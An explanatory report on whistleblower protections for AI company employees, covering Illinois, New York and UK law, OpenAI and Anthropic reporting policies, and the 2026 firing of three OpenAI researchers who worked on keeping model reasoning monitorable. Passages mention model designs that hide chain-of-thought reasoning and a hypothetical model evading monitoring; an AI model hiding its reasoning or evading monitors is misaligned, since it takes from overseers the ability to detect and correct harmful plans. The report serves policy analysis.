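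Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53 in what covered employees can report and in requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Illinois also lets these employees report to the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, whereas California did not include its equivalent agency among the recipients for reports of danger.

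Other employees get more protection than they would in California. SB 315 amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. Neighbouring provisions of the Act specify who must receive a disclosure, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new provision does not. An employee who told a newspaper about a violation could argue that the law protects her, though a court might decide that legislators did not intend that.

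The Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a practice that she believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice breaks no law. It sets no minimum number of victims, so the engineer who feared for 30 hospital patients would probably have a good claim if she worked in Chicago.

SB 315 has some weaknesses. Large developers do not have to follow their own frameworks until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). During 2027, an employee could report a false statement or a concealed incident as a violation, but skipping a promised weapons test would not in itself break the act. The act also creates no right to sue and sets no fine for retaliation, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

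SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. A court might correct the mistake, but for now an employee can't be sure her report will stay out of public view.

### New York: a section that disappeared

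New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as SB 315, has no whistleblower protections, although the bill had them when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A company that retaliated could have owed the employee a penalty of up to $10,000.

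That section is missing from S. 6953-B, the version on the New York State Senate's website that the legislature passed in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that an amendment removed it but gives no reason, and legislators do not appear to have publicly explained the removal.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sought to rewrite the bill along the lines of California's SB 53, as AI companies had urged, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The rewrite could have restored whistleblower protections, but New York's final law does not include California's whistleblower rules. The law firm Davis Polk lists this among the main differences between the two states' final laws.

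New York's strong general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, makes the omission less important. Since legislators expanded it in 2021, an employee has needed only a reasonable belief that her employer broke the law, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. She can report a breach of the RAISE Act on that basis. The law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public, even when nobody has broken a law. Senator Jessica Ramos, who sponsored the changes, told CNYBJ that they cover independent contractors. Before going to the authorities, an employee usually has to try to tell her employer, except in emergencies and some other cases.

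A freelance tester in New York who fears for 30 hospital patients can therefore have protection that SB 53 would not give her. The dropped section would not have helped her either, because its threshold was 100 casualties. Legislators may have thought they could do without the section because it overlapped with general employment law. But the section would also have required developers to post notices of employees' rights, and AI researchers may not know that a general employment law protects them.

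### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom also relies on general law. It never had to adopt *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* because EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020, a year before the deadline. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken, provided they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. This protection covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but generally not job applicants or people who are genuinely self-employed. Reports to an employer or a designated regulator qualify most easily, while disclosures to the press have to meet stricter conditions. Parliament does not appear to have passed any AI-specific whistleblower protections. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill introduced in 2025, proposed a new AI authority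 but no new protection for insiders.

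## Company reporting channels and the disclosures of 2024 to 2026

Most insiders who report a problem go to their employer first. In 2021, 75% of successful cases at the SEC came from people who had done so, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). In Beri and Baker's smaller sample, the share was half. So a company's own reporting policy often determines what happens to a warning before any regulator hears of it.

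### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time.

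| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | A manager, human resources, Legal or a hotline called the Integrity Line | For safety concerns, colleagues in normal discussion, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line; for misconduct, also Legal, human resources or security investigators | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
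| Anonymity | Through the Integrity Line | Through the Integrity Line, with two-way messages | Through a tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX |
| Appeal | None | None | None in AIWI's summary |
| Outside recipients | Government agencies | Government agencies and legislatures | None in AIWI's summary |

Under its original policy, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct but referred concerns about launches or the company's general direction to the teams responsible for them. An engineer's complaint that a launch was reckless could therefore have gone to the people planning it.

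In the current version, OpenAI (2026) treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Its examples include gaps in testing and failure to follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Compliance team reviews each concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision is safe. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation.

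Reports of misconduct do get an investigation, so an employee in the earlier example would do well to report the skipped weapons test as misconduct. OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes breaches of law, and skipping the test would probably breach SB 53.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. It may also check for retaliation about a month after closing certain cases. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and finds that it wholly or partly meets eight of the group's 13 recommendations. But the policy doesn't promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

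OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. That protection seems to have disappeared, since the main text of the 2026 version has no such ban, although OpenAI says it has no access to the technical data that could reveal who used the Integrity Line.

An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal, but can go to a public authority at any time without telling OpenAI. The policy mentions reporting "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to California's Attorney General. It lists only public bodies as outside authorities, which excludes independent evaluators such as METR. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels", both of which became important in October 2026.

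Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior figure responsible for the framework that the reports concern. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held the post when the policy appeared. The president, who receives reports about the officer, is another founder. An employee might reasonably doubt whether either would welcome news that the framework had failed, but both have the authority to fix a problem quickly. AIWI notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to promise publicly to monitor how well its reporting system works. Anthropic also seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, though this doesn't necessarily mean that an employee can report to an evaluator.

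Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes for safety concerns, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic also gave the institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, information about how the company protects people who report externally.

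### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether it would publish one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees. This is a weak reason, since job applicants might want to know how the company treats people who raise concerns. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, declined to answer the question in the same survey.

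Unpublished policies may still be good, though AIWI thinks they are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's and has no way to check. SB 53 requires every large developer to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, whether or not the developer publishes its policy.

Some companies have been hostile to whistleblowing. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. The book was not about AI safety, but the case could show Meta's AI researchers how the company might treat them if they left and criticized it. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower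 protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

### When the company's lawyers receive the report

A company lawyer's client is the company. If an engineer tells the legal department that managers skipped a weapons test, the lawyer may want the test done, but must also prepare for a possible investigation by a regulator or lawsuit by the engineer. If she sues, the company could use what she said to defend itself. It could also claim legal privilege over the lawyers' discussions of her report, which might keep those discussions out of court. The National Whistleblower Center, quoted by AIWI, warns that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government.

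OpenAI has reduced this conflict by putting its Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line. AIWI considers it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department and senior executives. The legal department can still receive reports of misconduct, and lawyers attached to the security team can lead investigations.

Reporting internally also appears to be riskier. According to AIWI, people who first went to their employer account for 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented. If they also made up 75% of everyone who reported, their risk of retaliation was about six times that of people who went straight to the regulator. This estimate is rough because the 75% figure covers only successful cases in a single year. The most likely explanation is that a company can't punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about.

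Legal protection can also be weaker for reports made inside the company. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover someone who has reported only to her employer. SB 53 does protect reports to a superior. Even so, AIWI advises AI employees to consult their own lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. Following this advice takes time, and if the danger is a test a few days away, the employee's manager may be the only person who can cancel it in time.

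### Why staff censor themselves

Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer points out that they may then lose future payouts from their shares. A policy that forbids retaliation may not protect them, because employment contracts commonly preserve the company's right to dismiss at will, and a court might not treat the policy as binding. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

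Self-censorship can begin long before anyone considers a formal report. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI had felt a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. A researcher who drops a paper for this reason files no complaint, so nobody can count such cases. Kokotajlo had recently left OpenAI in protest, and the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

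### Testing and security at OpenAI in 2024

Kokotajlo also gave one of the few specific accounts of a skipped safety step. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The board was a voluntary arrangement, so Microsoft faced no penalty. The disclosure came more than a year after the test, when the model was already on sale.

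A month later, The Washington Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had compressed safety testing for another model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The limit at stake was OpenAI's own safety framework, adopted only months earlier.

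Senators then wrote to OpenAI about its safety testing, employment practices and public promises, and asked for answers by 13 August, according to Senator Schatz's office (2024). The employees had prompted official questions, but no authority had the power to decide whether one week of testing was enough. Even under SB 53, a complaint about a rushed test would be hard to prove unless the framework specified how long testing should take.

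Jan Leike had already criticised OpenAI publicly when he resigned in May. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that the company should devote much more effort to security, monitoring and preparedness, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work. Leike's former job made his criticism credible, but he was describing priorities rather than a breach that an investigator could check.

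Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board, and the HR department gave him an official warning for doing so, according to his account in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. It also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and accused both of leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

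In Aschenbrenner's case, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He disputes that it was sensitive, and says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. If a witness or a document confirmed this, it would be unusually strong evidence of retaliation, because employers rarely state such a motive. The six-month gap is weaker evidence, because it helps him only if OpenAI knew about the document for some time and acted only after the memo.

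### A dismissal, a petition and a resignation in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and had doubted whether the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a male colleague's complaint of sex discrimination and denied any connection with concerns she had raised. She called the allegation false. Public evidence does not establish why she was dismissed. She had raised her objections inside the company, and they concerned a serious danger to children but not a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would have protected them only if she had reported a breach of law.

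That summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Two years earlier, 13 people had signed the "right to warn" letter. A company can less easily single out one signatory among a thousand, but such a petition does not necessarily tell outsiders anything new.

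Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, before his equity vested. He warned the public that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in Hindustan Times. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of crossing a particular safety limit, so his warning gave regulators nothing to investigate. It still had a large political effect, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. The New York Times was still reporting on staff warnings on 29 September.

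### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping AI systems "monitorable". Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, some companies were considering designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

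Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

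Korbak had a different reason to speak to outsiders. OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and had made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders.

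On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

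Each researcher describes a different explanation:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, as the Associated Press (2026) reported.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive.

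All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, it said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said that the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

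The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees the day before. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It later said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

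### What remains unproven

Nobody has publicly shown who gave The Information its story, or that any of the three passed on a secret. OpenAI has not said what the further breach of trust was. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He acknowledges that an employer can have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence against the company, though it would have to answer in court.

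The claim of retaliation is also unproven. OpenAI had tolerated strong criticism from the three. Balesni had written publicly that he worked there and thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that it allowed him to say so. If OpenAI wanted to punish criticism, it had earlier opportunities. But by September the three were also arguing for limits on model design and for an outside investigator's access, which could have cost the company far more than a critical post.

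The researchers have become less certain about the motive. Balesni first wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He later said that part of him hoped for a more innocent explanation, that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

As of December 2026, no lawsuit or retaliation complaint by the three, or ruling on their dismissal, appears to be public. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams, but no reply appears to be public. California's suit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced it, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, and he encouraged anyone with relevant information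 to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Korbak and Balesni both worked on the internal investigation of the attack, so they would be obvious witnesses. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would probably give them immunity if they gave trade secrets to his office in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law.

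### What each side would have to prove

If the three sued under SB 53, they would first have to show that they were covered employees. This would probably be easy for Korbak, who had helped investigate a serious incident, and might be easy for the others, since they too worked on safety.

They would then have to identify a protected disclosure. A concern that one of them raised with a superior might be enough, but conversations with Greenblatt or METR would not. A judge could see Balesni's proposal that the whole industry should avoid certain designs as policy advice. A warning that a particular OpenAI model could evade monitoring and cause mass casualties would come much closer to the "specific and substantial danger" that the law requires. Alternatively, they could show that they had reported a breach of OpenAI's published framework.

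Next, each researcher would have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. Internal messages would be the best evidence. An email in which an executive complained about Balesni's proposal while discussing whether to fire him could be enough, even if the executive also cared about leaks. The timing helps the researchers a little, since OpenAI dismissed them within weeks of the disputes over monitorability and METR's access. But the dismissals also came a month after a suspected leak, so the timing fits either explanation.

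OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It could point to its written policy, which treats unauthorised disclosure and unapproved channels as misconduct. The researchers would presumably ask how it had treated other employees who used Signal. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If dozens of colleagues used them without punishment, OpenAI would struggle to explain why it fired these three. Its defence would be much stronger if it had fired others for the same conduct.

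Because the messages are missing, OpenAI cannot use their contents to prove a leak, and the researchers cannot use them to show that the messages were harmless. Greenblatt could testify, but he was the suspected leaker and METR has since hired him. Wang's case depends less on him, because the inbox's access records and her requests to the IT department should still exist.

Wang might also have a claim that does not depend on whistleblower law. California bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, and signing a petition that asks the US government to slow AI development probably counts. She would still have to show that she was dismissed because of the petition, which more than a thousand other people also signed.

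### Whether an outside evaluator counts as a recipient

Talking to an evaluator such as METR is probably not a protected disclosure under any of the main American laws or bills. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but METR is a private non-profit with no power to enforce the law. Under the federal bill S. 1792, an evaluator who worked inside the company under contract might conceivably count as someone with the power to investigate, but the bill does not name evaluators.

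An employer's permission gives an employee weak protection. Korbak's job included talking to METR, yet he says that OpenAI fired him over how he did it. A company can authorise a conversation in general and later object to the app, the level of detail or the number of messages. Unless the rules are in writing, the employee learns what is forbidden only after doing it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit these conversations. An evaluator may work with several competing developers, and researchers who move between evaluators take knowledge with them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, but excluded some subjects, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. But the dispute at OpenAI began with an architecture that might make a model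 harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could not describe the design to METR, despite METR's broader access.

Evaluators will miss much of what they are looking for if employees are afraid to speak. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang fears staff will not tell auditors what is really going on. Both have an interest in making these claims, and OpenAI responds that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. But even a few frightened employees could matter if they are on the small team that knows about a skipped test.

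An employee can reduce the risk by reporting the danger to a superior or the Attorney General before she speaks to an evaluator. That report would be protected, but the company could still punish her if it showed that the real reason was her later conversation with the evaluator. It would be better for legislators to add approved evaluators to the list of recipients and require them to keep secrets. A developer could also appoint an evaluator to run its anonymous reporting channel, which would not require a new law.

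The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its reply of 9 October, OpenAI agreed with their broader recommendations but did not provide those rules. The rules could be short, covering which evaluators employees may speak to, through which apps, on which subjects, and whom to ask when in doubt.

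## What other industries show about who reports and how long secrets hold

AI companies have had too few public cases of insider reporting to show how often their employees report what they see or what persuades them to do it, but other industries have had thousands.

### Thirty people who reported

Beri and Baker set out to advise governments on designing a whistleblower office for AI. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing, the reports and the apparent motives. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their percentages are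 minimums.

At least 87% of these whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least 33% also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers whose main reasons were integrity, justice and altruism, even though their lawsuits could earn them a reward.

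Retaliation could be extreme. Employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers in the sample, and at least four people received death threats. Yet only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were identified anyway. The number who tried is probably low because of how Beri and Baker chose their cases, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous enough to appear on a list.

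The sample includes only people who reported, so the 87% figure does not show that morality explains who reports. Colleagues who knew as much but kept quiet might have had the same principles. Beri and Baker looked for information about these colleagues but found too little to publish as data.

Their ten recommendations draw on economic research as well as on the cases. They want an AI whistleblower office to

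- pay a large share of any fine to the person whose report led to it, and make fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law;
- forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face violence;
- accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a website, and protect reporters' identities from hackers;
- employ enough staff to sort the reports;
- publicise itself through press releases and compulsory training, win public endorsements, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

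### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, avoided part of this bias by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. They collected 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, then narrowed them to 216 alleged frauds by keeping only large US companies and removing weak cases, such as those that judges had dismissed. For each alleged fraud, they searched about 800 news articles to find who first revealed it. For the energy company Enron, they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called its whistleblower.

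Employees uncovered 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators, such as those for aviation or energy, each uncovered 13%. The true share for employees may be higher, because some of the journalists may have had a secret source inside the company. Beri and Baker's figure of at least 90% is the share of famous whistleblowers who were insiders, whereas the 17% is the share of corporate frauds that employees uncovered, and most of those frauds came to light in other ways.

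The employees in this study also hid their identities far more often than Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities.

Insiders play a larger role in data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from around the world, using details supplied by investigators. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds.

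Most of these cases involved people stealing from their own employer, which would usually be glad to know. But when a developer has decided to skip a safety test, the managers who receive the report may be the ones who made the decision. A similar problem may help explain why, in the survey, frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. Executives may simply be better at hiding fraud, but their subordinates also have more to fear from reporting them.

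Tips are also fairly slow. According to ACFE, frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with about six or seven months for frauds caught by surveillance or automated monitoring. A frontier developer could monitor its own tests automatically, but outsiders would learn of a breach only if the company shared the results.

### The case for paying AI insiders

SB 53 and the federal bill S. 1792 offer no rewards. They are meant to restore what an employee loses through retaliation, so at best she ends up where she started. A reward would give her a reason to take the risk, which matters more in an industry where one person's equity can be worth millions of dollars.

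The best evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from American health care. The federal False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government collect between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Health companies are especially exposed to this law because the government pays for so much treatment. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. The successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average.

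They found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made employees more likely to expose fraud. This is weak evidence that legislators may not get more reports from employees of AI companies by offering them job protection alone. The data ended only two years after Congress passed the act, and the Department of Labor rejected most early retaliation complaints.

Rewards may also deter companies from breaking the law. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in 2010. They used F-scores, which estimate from a company's accounts how likely it is to be committing fraud. Among companies that had not previously faced a state reward law, these scores fell by up to 22% after the programme began, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Chicago Booth also reports Lee's finding that audit fees tended to fall by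 5% after state reward laws began to apply to a company, perhaps because auditors saw less risk of fraud. Both measures are indirect, and companies may only have become better at producing accounts that look honest.

Copying the SEC's programme would not pay AI insiders well, because the fines are too small. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not qualify. Even if it did, the reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would get nothing, since there would be no fine to share.

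A legislature could pay larger rewards from a general fund, but Beri and Baker point out that if a reward exceeded the fine, a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it and split the profit. Raising the fines would be safer and would also deter violations better. For dangers that break no law, a modest fixed payment for each report that investigators confirm might work better than a percentage.

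### False reports, delay and trust

Critics of rewards worry that they attract false reports. The SEC does receive many useless tips. It got about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year and made awards to only 48 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). But two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, so the total is weak evidence of how ordinary employees respond to money. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found, in an earlier version of their paper, that rewards for exposing fraud against the government improved detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

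However, a lawsuit takes much more effort than an online form, and AI has made forms even easier to fill in. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. An AI office could use the same rule, but it would still have to read the tips. For the companies, the number of false reports matters less than the chance that one leads to a fine, and careful investigation can keep that chance low.

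Employees may also wait for a violation to grow, because a bigger fine means a bigger reward. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. So delay is a real problem, though greed may not be the cause, since frightened people also delay. Waiting also puts the reward at risk, because the SEC pays only for original information and a colleague may report first. Delay would be more dangerous in AI, where an employee who waited a month to report a planned hacking test might be too late to prevent an accident. Rewards could be larger for reports that arrive before any harm occurs, so that employees would profit from reporting early.

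The effect on trust is harder to measure. A large reward would presumably make product teams more likely to exclude safety researchers, as Joshua Achiam feared. The SEC's experience is mildly reassuring. Most of the whistleblowers behind its successful cases in 2021 had told their employer first, although the SEC doesn't require this. It encourages the practice by sometimes paying more to people who use their company's own reporting system. These facts don't show how often colleagues kept potential whistleblowers out of meetings.

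Money could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting by making an act of conscience look like a business decision. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence of this, but found that rewards increase reporting overall.

Paying for tips does not ensure that an agency acts on them. The SEC's tips rose from about 18,000 in 2023 to 26,000 in 2026, while its enforcement actions fell by 56%, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they deliberately brought fewer cases to concentrate on serious ones. A government that wanted to be lenient with AI companies could also bring fewer cases, however generously it paid their employees for tips.

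### The arithmetic of secrecy

How long a company can hide a breach depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose that *n* people know, and that each has the same probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays silent for the year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one report is therefore

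1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is about 10% with ten people and about 87% with 200. Over five years, the chance with ten people rises to about 40%.

Secrecy is often easier than these figures suggest, because the chance of a report depends on how many people know about the breach, not how many work at the company. In the earlier example, 400 engineers use a model that never had its weapons test, but perhaps only eight people know that the test never took place. With *p* at 1%, the chance of a report within a year is then about 8%, not 98%. Dividing the work into compartments, or leaving more of it to AI systems, would further reduce the number of people who know.

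The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues share managers, friends and beliefs. Suppose that at half of all companies employees are so loyal that nobody ever reports, while at the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen company with 200 witnesses produces a report falls from 87% to 49%. For a company with ten witnesses, the chance hardly changes. Shared loyalty therefore lowers the chance of a report most in large groups, where the formula predicts that a report is most likely.

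Fear can also affect everyone at once. If a company fires one suspected leaker and *p* drops from 1% to 0.2% among the 200 people who remain, the chance of a report within a year falls to about 33%.

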